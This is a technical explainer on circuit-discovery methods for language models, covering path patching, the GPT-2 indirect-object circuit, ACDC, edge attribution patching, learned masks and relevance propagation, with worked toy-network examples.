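Researchers also call patching an "interchange intervention", especially when they use it to test a claim about what a unit represents. They use the claim to predict the output of a patched run, then check the prediction.

For example, suppose D represents whether x2 is on. Then copying D's activity from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1) should change nothing, since x2 is on in both. But D is 0 in the first run, so y falls from 4 to 1 and the hypothesis fails. If D instead represents whether both inputs are on, y should fall in this test, as it does. Copying D from (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) should also raise y from 1 to 4, and it does.

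Geiger, Richardson and Potts used such tests in 2020 on the language model BERT, for a task about whether one word's meaning entails another's. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a later version on whole sentences. In that version, Geiger and colleagues linked two examples if the predictions held when they swapped activity in both directions. The claim held exactly within groups of examples that were all linked to one another, but this restricted it to a narrow set of inputs.

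### Changing only what one unit sends to another

Patching a unit changes everything that depends on it, so this test cannot show whether the unit affects the output directly or through later units. For example, if a later head reads from an earlier one and both affect the output, the earlier head may act only through the later one, or it may act directly while the later one boosts or dampens the result.

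Path patching can, because it changes what a sender h delivers to a receiver r and leaves h's other connections alone. Wang and colleagues did this in four runs:

1. Run the model on the original input and record all activity.
2. Do the same for the counterfactual input.
3. Run the original input again with h at its counterfactual activity and every other attention head fixed at its original activity. MLP blocks recompute. Record the input that r would now receive, and call it r*.
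4. Run the original input once more with r's input set to r* and everything after r recomputing.

The effect of the path is then

effect(h → r) = m(original) − m(original, with r's input set to r*)

Fixing the other heads in the third run blocks any route from h to r that passes through another head. If r is the final residual stream, the result is h's direct effect on the logits. This direct effect still includes routes through MLP blocks, because the MLP blocks are recomputed rather than fixed.

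Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised this to any set of paths from input to output. They write the network as one long formula and give each occurrence of the input its own label, so that every path has its own copy. For the five-unit network this gives

y = 3 ReLU(2 ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) − 2) + ReLU(ReLU(w))

where u and w are both copies of x1, and v is x2. If P is the set of paths that a researcher claims to matter, and G is the formula with N separate inputs, the test is to compute

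G(z₁, …, z_N), with z_i from the original input if path i is in P, and from the counterfactual input otherwise

If the claim is right, the output should stay close to the original. When the original input is x1 = x2 = 1 and the counterfactual input is x1 = x2 = 0, changing only u gives y = 1 and changing only w gives y = 3. So most of x1's influence runs through A and D. Changing x1 as a whole would not reveal this.

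Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. The account that Elhage and colleagues had drawn from the weights amounts to three claims about paths: the query comes from the current token, the key from a previous-token head, and the value from the attended token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the induction heads counterfactual input along every path except these three and measured how much the loss changed on each token. They compared this with the change when every path carried counterfactual input.

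On this scale, where 100% means no change in loss on any token, the three claims together scored 28.2%. Allowing the other first-layer heads to pass on information about the same tokens raised the score to 48.6%, and then allowing the heads to match up to three tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One of the induction heads also seemed to repeat earlier tokens whether or not the text before them matched, and adding the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. So the simple circuit exists, but the heads in this trained model do much more than it describes.

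### How Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of path patching, and one of the first, came in 2022, when Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" in the sentences about Mary and John. This task is known as indirect object identification. They generated the sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. As counterfactuals they used the sentences with three unrelated names, in which nothing marks one name as the right answer.

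Wang and colleagues began at the logits and path-patched every head at the last position. Patching three of the heads lowered the metric sharply. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", and Wang and colleagues suspected that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they multiplied the residual stream at each name by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads raised the metric. These also attend to names but lower their logits, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model avoid large losses when it is wrong.

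Wang and colleagues then asked why the copying heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John". They used path patching into these heads' queries and found four earlier heads. When they patched all four, the copying heads paid more attention to the first "John". The four heads attend to the second "John", so something must already have marked it as a repeat. By patching into the four heads' values, they found heads that attend from the second "John" either to the first "John" or to the token just after the first. Induction heads attend to the token after an earlier match, as the second group does, so they patched into that group's keys and found two previous-token heads.

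The complete circuit has 26 heads. The first number in each label below is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Keep the name movers from attending to "John" |
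| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repeat by matching the token before |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Supply the keys that the induction heads match |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for subject, here "John". To find out what these heads send, Wang and colleagues replaced their output with output from sentences that changed the repeated name, its position or both. The metric was close to

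m ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 if the information about position is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the information about the name is unchanged, 0 if it comes from a random name and −1 if it points to the wrong name. When both were reversed, the metric was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Here the two effects are nearly additive, unlike those of A and C.

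Most of the signal therefore encodes the position of the first "John" rather than the name. The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering this information in those heads' output lowered the metric by at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

If this account is right, the model should make more errors when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then gave "John" the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

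The circuit leaves out MLP blocks, but they still matter, because removing all of them after the first layer lowered the metric to −1.1. Wang and colleagues also did not work out what controls where the S-inhibition heads attend.

Zhang and Nanda later tried to find the same heads by patching each head separately, without tracing paths. They found just one of the three name movers when the counterfactual changed only the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when the counterfactual changed the two earlier names. They also missed one negative head when they measured the probability of "Mary" instead of the logit difference. That probability was only 0.03 in the counterfactual run, so the head could lower it by at most 0.03.

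They also found signs that random noise disrupts this circuit. Name movers' attention to "Mary" normally averaged 0.58. With noise added to the second "John", their attention to the two names was almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference after a swap of names, but only about half of it after noise.

Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which looks for signs of the model's errors in its activity, reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they counted an answer as correct whenever the right name had a higher logit than the other name.

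### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. They removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any, and the metric fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun copying "Mary" to the output. Path patching had shown large effects for the name movers because it holds every other head fixed, so those heads cannot respond.

Four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers before the removal. Others attended to both names equally, or mainly to "John". The negative heads also changed, and 10.7 began to help. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this self-repair to the two negative heads. These heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so without the name movers they have less to suppress. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

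Self-repair, in which later units compensate for a removed head, makes ablation understate that head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 2 to the metric and later units make up 70% of the loss when it is removed, a figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite from a study of self-repair. Ablation then lowers the metric by only 0.6, so a head that adds 1 and has no backup would seem more important.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found attention layers that compensated for one another even in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the effect beyond sentences with two names, for many individual heads in Pythia-1B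 over a million tokens of ordinary text, and in models of other sizes and families, though the repair was incomplete. It appeared even in the last layer, where no later head or MLP block could compensate. The final rescaling of the stream may explain some of the repair there.

Researchers can look for backups by removing heads in groups, but they have to choose the groups. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Wang and colleagues found these backups because they already knew which three heads to remove together.

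### Cheaper path patching

Even without groups, path patching takes a lot of computation, because each newly found head becomes a receiver and the researcher has to test all earlier heads against it. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the computation with accelerated path patching, which discards unpromising heads first.

They combine two cheap scores. One, from an existing pruning method, uses the size of a head's weights and statistics of its activity. This tends to discard heads that matter only for a specific task, so they added a second score based on how much activity differs between original and counterfactual inputs:

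score = |W_ij| × ‖X_original − X_counterfactual‖

W_ij is a weight and X is the activity it multiplies. A head with the same activity on both inputs scores close to zero. Some of those heads are still necessary, so Andersen and colleagues keep any head selected by either score. They then run an automatic version of path patching on the heads they kept, in which those with unusually large effects become the next receivers.

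Andersen and colleagues tested this accelerated form of path patching on five tasks in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The first stage removed 56% of heads on average, and total computation fell by 60% to 93%. When they set all heads outside the circuit to their counterfactual activity, the circuits found by the accelerated method kept 70.4% of the logit difference on average. They report 76.0% for ordinary path patching, but their results for each task and model average 74.6%.

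The circuits overlapped less than these averages suggest. Across the 20 combinations of task and model, the faster method found about 64% of the heads that ordinary path patching found, and about 72% of the heads it selected were also in the path-patching circuits. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it found 19 heads that kept 82.5% of the logit difference, while ordinary path patching found 21 that kept 97.0%. Some of the disagreement may arise because the circuits from ordinary path patching were not always the smallest or best available.

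A head discarded in the first stage cannot return later, even if its effect would have been large. The method also covers only attention heads, so it would miss much of any behaviour that depends on MLP blocks, such as recalling facts. Andersen and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, using the same first stage with other searches, including ACDC, which automatically tests connections and removes those with small effects.

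## Automatic search for the connections that matter

Wang and colleagues decided by hand which heads to patch next. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, and any subset of them could be the circuit. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), finding the smallest subset that preserves a behaviour is intractable. Automatic methods therefore look for a good circuit without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

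### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the usual practice of working back from the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe it as follows:

1. Start with a circuit that contains every edge.
2. Visit the units in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current unit, replace the activity it carries with its value on the counterfactual input. Run the model, with all previously removed edges also at their counterfactual values.
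4. If the result is worse by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

Conmy and colleagues usually measured "worse" by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's, but any other behaviour metric can be used instead. For the five-unit network, the fall in y is enough. The table shows a run with x1 = x2 = 1 as the original input, the all-zero input as the counterfactual and τ = 2.

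| Edge tested | y before | y after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| E→y | 4 | 3 | remove |
| D→y | 3 | 0 | keep |
| B→E | 3 | 3 | remove |
| A→D | 3 | 0 | keep |
| C→D | 3 | 0 | keep |

ACDC then keeps the edges from the inputs to A and C and removes the one to B. The circuit gives y = 3, so its faithfulness is 3/4.

A threshold of 0.5 would keep every edge. A threshold of 3.5 would remove them all, because the threshold limits the loss at each step and not the total loss. Cutting E→y reduces the output by 1, and cutting D→y then reduces it by 3. Both losses are below 3.5, but together they eliminate the whole output.

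The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests edges. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer in which two heads form an OR gate, meaning either one is enough to produce the output. ACDC tests one head's edge, finds that nothing changes because the other head is still there, and removes it. The second edge is now essential, so the finished circuit contains only the head tested second.

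### Recovering circuits that people had traced

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours whose circuits other researchers had traced by hand. One was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC selected 68 edges, all in the hand-traced circuit, and found all five of that circuit's component types. On the indirect-object task, one run found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed.

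Those nine heads did not include the negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name. When ACDC maximises the logit difference, removing a head that lowers it improves the result, so ACDC always removes such heads. With KL divergence, ACDC kept the negative heads only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 edges, including some to heads outside the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

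Lowering the threshold generally recovers more of the known edges but also includes more edges outside the known set. Conmy and colleagues summarised this trade-off with the area under a curve that plots the share of known edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. An area of 1 means perfect recovery. The next table gives ACDC's scores under three settings. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLP blocks predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

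| Task | KL divergence, counterfactual values | Task's own metric, counterfactual values | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

These scores are measured against hand-traced circuits, which Conmy and colleagues say probably include some unnecessary edges and miss others. They had more reliable ground truth for two tiny transformers compiled from written programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activity with zeros, but scored only 0.679 and 0.200 with counterfactual values. So the advice to prefer counterfactual values, though sound for language models, failed for these two transformers.

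The docstring results also show that a circuit can closely match a hand-traced one and still fail to reproduce the model's preference for right names. At a threshold of τ = 0.095, ACDC found 34 edges that closely matched a hand-traced circuit of 37. The logit difference between right and wrong names averaged 0.48 for the full model, −1.7 for ACDC's circuit and −1.6 for the hand-traced one, so each circuit on its own favoured wrong names. At τ = 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges and the average rose to 0.58.

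ACDC needs about one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for each edge it tests. A run on the indirect-object task took 8 minutes on an A100 graphics processor when each head's queries, keys and values were not treated separately, but some runs that kept many edges took hours. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of units, and each pass also takes more compute in a larger model.

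### Estimating every edge from one backward pass

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to avoid a separate run for each edge. A gradient measures how fast the behaviour metric would change if a unit's activity changed slightly. The backward pass, a procedure already used in training, computes the gradients for every unit at once. Neel Nanda proposed using gradients to approximate patching, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the idea to edges.

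Let e be the activity an edge carries on the original input and e′ its value on the counterfactual input. Treating the metric m as a straight line near e gives

m(e′) ≈ m(e) + (e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

The last term estimates the effect of patching the edge. One forward pass on the counterfactual input gives e′, and a forward and a backward pass on the original input give e and the gradient. These three passes are enough to score every edge, however many there are. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

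In the five-unit network at x1 = x2 = 1, a small increase in A raises D's input by twice as much, and y rises by three times as much as D. The gradient along A→D is therefore 6. A falls by 1 between the original and counterfactual inputs, so EAP predicts that y will fall by 6. It falls by only 3, because D reaches zero once A has fallen by 0.5 and cannot fall further.

EAP can also make the opposite error. With (0, 1) as the original input and (1, 1) as the counterfactual, D starts well below the point where it becomes active. A slight increase in A doesn't activate D, so the gradient and the EAP score are both zero. But replacing A's activity along A→D with its counterfactual value would turn D on and raise y by 3.

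Zero gradients also prevent plain EAP from using KL divergence. The divergence between the model and an unpatched copy of itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics instead.

In a comparison on the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks, EAP had the largest area under the curve on two, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. But EAP approximated patching poorly. On the docstring task, the scores from EAP and real patching had an R² of only 0.27, so one accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the other. EAP also tended to overestimate effects by about a factor of two.

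EAP may have done so well partly because an edge with the wrong score can still rank above edges that matter less. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept gave better results on the docstring task than EAP alone, and they recommend running EAP first, then ACDC. ACDC tests each edge only once, so the compute it needs grows with the number of edges, not exponentially with the number of units as they say.

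### Averaging the gradient between two inputs

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce EAP's errors by taking the gradient at several points between the two inputs. They call the method EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input tokens. Words have no halfway points, so they blend the vectors that represent the tokens. If z is the list of vectors for the original input and z′ the list for the counterfactual, the score of an edge from u to v is

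score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/n) Σₖ ∂L/∂z_v, evaluated at z′ + (k/n)(z − z′), for k = 1 to n

Here z_u and z′_u are unit u's outputs on the two inputs, z_v is the input to unit v, and L is a loss, such as the metric with its sign reversed.

Suppose both inputs to the five-unit network rise together from 0 to 1. When they equal α, D computes ReLU(3α − 2), which is zero until α reaches 2/3. The gradient along A→D is 0 for the first two thirds and 6 for the last third, so it averages 2. The gradient along C→D averages 1. These averages add up to 3, which is D's contribution to y.

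| Edge | Fall in y when only this edge is cut | Size of EAP score | Size of EAP-IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D→y | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E→y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B→E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A→D | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| C→D | 3 | 3 | 1 |

EAP-IG divides D's contribution between its two inputs, whereas patching measures what would be lost without each one. Both sets of numbers are correct, but EAP-IG's can mislead a researcher who is deciding which connections to cut, because C→D and E→y both score 1 even though cutting C→D does three times as much damage as cutting E→y.

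The figures of 2 and 1 also assume infinitely many steps. With five steps, the number Hanna and colleagues used, D is active at two of the five points and the scores are 2.4 and 1.2. Five steps need about five times as many gradient calculations as EAP, but still far fewer than one pass per edge. Blending the inputs also makes KL divergence usable, since its gradient is no longer zero at the intermediate points.

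Researchers can apply EAP-IG to behaviours without a neat template if they can construct the pairs of inputs. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, started with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the small model GPT-Neo-125M repeats word for word. They found the point at which shortening the prompt slightly made the model stop repeating the passage, then used EAP-IG to find the fewest edges that preserved 85% of the behaviour. The resulting circuits contained at most 5% of the edges. Circuits that could start a memorised passage could also continue one, but circuits found for continuing a passage could not start one.

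### Faithfulness against overlap

Hanna and colleagues objected to judging circuits by their overlap with hand-traced ones, because a circuit can include nearly all the known heads and still fail to reproduce the behaviour if it lacks one essential edge. They measured faithfulness instead, on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject–verb agreement and matching capitals to countries. They set every edge outside the circuit to its counterfactual value and looked for circuits that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges.

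EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and more faithful on many tasks, although both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with the reference circuits. Hanna and colleagues also ranked edges by actually patching each one, which removes the approximation error. This sometimes, but not always, gave more faithful circuits than either gradient method. Even exact scores for individual edges don't capture how edges work together. ACDC partly captures this because it tests each edge in a circuit from which it has already removed others.

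*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that runs 13 discovery algorithms through one interface. The recommended default is EAP-IG. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, finding and evaluating a circuit took 66 seconds with EAP, 87 with EAP-IG and 3,322 with ACDC.

In the same test, EAP-IG's circuit fully recovered the behaviour when everything outside it took counterfactual values, and scored 0.70 when everything outside it was set to zero. ACDC scored 0.21 and 0.04 under the same two conditions. These scores are less informative than the run times because the comparison is unfair to ACDC, as Seth and colleagues acknowledge. They required every method to return a fixed number of units, while ACDC selects edges and keeps however many pass its threshold.

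### Learning which edges to keep

Other methods learn which edges to keep, much as Gao and colleagues learned which units to keep when they pruned their sparse models. Each edge gets a trainable number between 0 and 1, called a mask, while the model's weights stay fixed. If g_uv is the mask for the edge from u to v, then v receives

Σ_u [g_uv z_u + (1 − g_uv) z′_u]

A mask of 1 passes on the activity from the current run, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the counterfactual activity. Training minimises a sum such as

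distance between the full model's output and the masked model's + λ × (sum of all masks)

A larger λ favours smaller circuits. Rounding every mask to 0 or 1 at the end gives the circuit.

We can use 4 − y as the distance in the five-unit network, with the same pair of inputs as before. The route through E has three edges, counting the one from x1, and adds 1 to y, so it is worth keeping only if λ is below 1/3. The route through D has five edges and adds 3, so it is worth keeping if λ is below 3/5. With λ = 0.5, the best circuit is A, C and D, the same one ACDC found with a threshold of 2. Training may still miss this circuit, because if the masks on A→D and C→D fall far enough early on to switch D off, the gradient along both edges becomes zero and nothing pushes the masks back up.

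Subnetwork Probing, an early method of this kind, learns masks for units instead of edges. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to use counterfactual values and found that it did somewhat worse than ACDC at recovering the three language-model circuits, with areas between 0.81 and 0.94. The adapted method also found only one of the two inputs to their OR gate. A penalty on size encourages leaving out the second input, because it adds nothing to the output while the first is present.

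Conmy and colleagues then ran the methods on networks whose weights they had shuffled, which could no longer perform the behaviour. All the methods fitted the trained network better than the shuffled one. But Subnetwork Probing also improved its fit on the shuffled network, clearly when activations were replaced with zeros and somewhat when they were replaced with counterfactual values. They took this as a sign that Subnetwork Probing is more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist. Drori later found the same problem with learned pruning in sparse models.

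Edge Pruning applies masks to the edges themselves. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports sparse, faithful circuits and an application to CodeLlama-13B, a model roughly a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. That run used 32 H100 GPUs. On small datasets the method is slower than EAP, and it may need more memory. The paper suggests narrowing the search first with a fast method such as EAP. The circuits for large models can still have hundreds of edges. The paper warns that even a circuit that matches the model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent how the model computes them.

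DiscoGP learns masks for individual weights as well as for edges. Masking weights can simplify the computation inside each unit, but it also adds many more values to train, so there are probably more ways to end up with a circuit that the full model doesn't use.

Most methods that learn masks need counterfactual inputs. IBCircuit, one of the algorithms in CircuitKIT, avoids them by penalising the information that passes through the masked model. On Seth and colleagues' indirect-object test, it scored 0.49 with everything outside the circuit set to counterfactual values and 0.71 with everything outside it set to zero.

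### Separating token positions

The searches so far usually treat an attention head as one unit at every position in the text. A head in the docstring model does two jobs at two positions, and Conmy and colleagues could not distinguish them using ACDC's output. Adding an edge's scores across positions can also hide the edge. If the edge raises the metric by 2 at one position and lowers it by 2 at another, its total score is 0.

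Position-aware search makes each unit at each position a separate point in the graph. Conmy and colleagues applied it to sentences such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", which GPT-2 small should continue with "she". They made separate units for five of the tokens and grouped the rest. In the resulting circuit, two heads carry information from the name to the word "is", and two later heads carry it from there to the end of the sentence. The MLP block in layer 7 had more incoming edges at "is" than any other unit in the circuit. Researchers who had used ACDC to study this task found that the heads' attention followed the same route in ordinary runs of the model.

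A search that separates token positions optimises the same quantity as the search it is based on, but must examine many more edges. Conmy and colleagues did not separate positions in the docstring task because the long prompts would have made the search much slower. Each position must also play the same role across examples, since an average over the fifth token means little if that token is a name in one sentence and a verb in another. Even ordinary EAP subtracts activity position by position, so both inputs in a pair must have the same number of tokens. By default, CircuitKIT discards pairs whose inputs differ in length.

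### Reusing a search on new behaviours

All of these methods start a new search for every behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a search policy with reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good sequences of decisions, and tested whether the policy could find circuits for behaviours it was not trained on.

The policy starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG scores highest for the behaviour. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the edges out of one unit, or stop. The model then runs once with the remaining edges, and the policy receives the change in

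Φ = w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of edges left, f is the circuit's faithfulness measured with KL divergence, τ is the target faithfulness, and w and λ are fixed weights. The first term favors small circuits. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only when f falls below τ.

Khadka trained one policy on 12 behaviours, four variants each of the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks. He then froze it and applied it to seven other behaviours. The policy kept 628 edges for choosing between "he" and "she", with a faithfulness of 0.997. It kept 1,175 edges for a simple syllogism about two statements, with a faithfulness of only 0.826. Brief further training on the syllogism reduced the circuit to 290 edges and raised its faithfulness to 0.92.

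The next table compares how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.9. EAP-IG's scores are based on the logit difference. For every behaviour except the first two, the policy had further training.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Policy | Forward passes for ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 11,918 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 | 4,383 |
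| "He" or "she" | 67 | 100 | 390 | 4,155 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | over 3,000 | 290 | 7,682 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 | 9,599 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours Khadka compared. The exception was naming a country's capital, where none of the three thresholds he tried gave a faithfulness above 0.72. EAP-IG used far less compute and did nearly as well as ACDC when the behaviour depended on a few edges, but it needed most of the candidate edges when the behaviour depended on many.

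The policy used about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, because Khadka ran it repeatedly and kept the most faithful circuit. ACDC averaged about 8,300. Training the policy took around 600,000 passes, so it would have to be reused on roughly a hundred behaviours before it saved computation overall, and its circuits would still usually be larger than ACDC's. Further training on a new behaviour takes another 40,000 passes, more than ACDC needs to search from scratch. Khadka claims that a search procedure can be learned and transferred, not that it saves computation.

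There is reasonable evidence for that claim. When Khadka trained new policies from scratch on each of the seven behaviours, for more than twice as long, their circuits were a median of 1.65 times larger than those of the transferred policy. The policy also did more than follow EAP-IG's ranking. A circuit of the same size chosen by score alone would have left out between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours. Khadka also reports that the circuits contain most or all of the units earlier researchers had named. This is weaker evidence, because several hundred edges can touch a large part of a model with only 156 heads and MLP blocks.

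The policy cannot recover an edge that EAP-IG leaves out of the first 3,000. Khadka excluded induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges. He has tested the policy only on that model, and the number of possible actions grows with the number of edges, so larger models would be harder to search.

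## Passing credit backwards from the output

Patching, and the gradient methods that approximate it, estimate how the output would change if a unit's activity were different. Another family of methods divides the network's actual output among the units that produced it, working back one layer at a time until every unit has a share.

### Relevance propagation and its rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to its own score. Each unit then passes its relevance on to its inputs, in proportion to how much each one added to its total. If a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij the weight from i to j, and R_j the relevance of j, then i receives from j

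R_i←j = R_j × a_i w_ij / z_j

where z_j is j's total before its nonlinear function. The relevance of i is the sum of what it receives from all later units. The rule is meant to ensure conservation, which Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, express as an equation: the relevances in every layer add up to the output score.

In the five-unit network at x1 = x2 = 1, y is 4, of which D's share is 3 and E's is 1. E passes its 1 to B. D's total is 2A + C − 2 = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. A contributes 2 to that total, so it gets 3 × 2/1 = 6. C gets 3 and the bias gets −6. These shares add up to 3, but A and C together have 9, although the network's output is only 4. If the researcher leaves the bias out of z_j, D's total becomes 3, so A gets 2 and C gets 1.

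Other rules include the ε-rule, which adds a small number ε to the denominator, and the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) recommend the ε-rule for sparser and less noisy scores, and the γ-rule when positive contributions matter more than negative ones. The table shows how each rule divides D's share of 3.

| Rule | A | C | Bias | Total |
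|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias counted as an input | 6 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| Bias left out | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| ε-rule with ε = 0.5 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| γ-rule with γ = 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

The division of credit depends on the rule. Conservation isn't enough to choose a rule, because three of these four divisions add up to 3. In magnitude, the first row matches the EAP scores for this network with an all-zero counterfactual, and the second matches the EAP-IG scores. None of the four matches the result of patching, in which removing either A or C alone lowers the output by 3.

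The first rule also becomes unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.1, D is only 0.1 and contributes 0.3 to y, but A still gets a score of 6 and the bias −6. The ε-rule limits such scores by keeping the denominator away from zero, but it loses some of the relevance.

A rule can even produce scores that barely depend on what the network has learned. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) cites tests in which researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones. One version of relevance propagation, which passes back only positive contributions, gave the same picture of the important pixels as it had with the original weights. Such a picture can't explain the trained network, even if it looks convincing.

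Xie and colleagues used relevance to find paths through image classifiers. In each layer, they added neurons to the path, starting with those with the highest positive relevance, until these accounted for more than a chosen fraction of the output score. With a fraction of 0.8, the path through a classifier of handwritten digits contained an average of 12.8% of the neurons in each layer. Setting these neurons to zero changed the prediction for 95.8% of the training images, while setting all the others to zero changed it for 1.9%. The second figure is more informative, because removing any eighth of the network might change many predictions. In a classifier trained on ten ImageNet classes, the same fraction selected 51.9% of the neurons, and removing the rest still changed 13.9% of predictions.

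Xie and colleagues wanted the paths for software testing, in which engineers measure how much of a program's logic their tests exercise. They clustered the training images' paths within each class and merged each cluster into one typical path. For a new image, one measure compares the neurons on its path with those on the typical path, layer by layer. A second compares how active the typical path's neurons are for the new image and for the most similar training image. They divided the range of each measure into 200 intervals and defined neuron path coverage as the share of intervals that a set of test images reaches. High coverage means that the test images use the network in varied ways, even if no one understands what the paths compute.

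### Dynamic slicing

Software debugging supplied another way to trace back from an output. Mark Weiser introduced program slicing in 1981 to find all the statements in a program that can affect a chosen variable. Dynamic slicing narrows this to the statements that did affect it in a particular run. An engineer debugging a failure can then read only a small part of the code.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image networks with a tool called NNSlicer. Almost every neuron in such a network has some effect on every output, so they had to decide which effects were large enough to keep. Their method has three phases:

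1. **Profiling.** Run the whole training set and record each neuron's average activation.
2. **Forward analysis.** Run the image of interest and subtract the average from each neuron's activation.
3. **Backward analysis.** Start at the chosen output and work back, giving each preceding neuron a contribution.

For a neuron n that adds up weighted inputs, the contribution of input i is

contribution_i = C_n × Δy_n × w_i Δx_i

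C_n is the credit that n has already received, Δy_n is the difference between n's activation and its average, and Δx_i is the same difference for the input. NNSlicer drops the smallest contributions as long as their combined influence on n stays below a threshold. For each remaining contribution, it adds 1 or −1 to the input's credit, depending on the contribution's sign, and discards the size because sizes are not comparable across layers.

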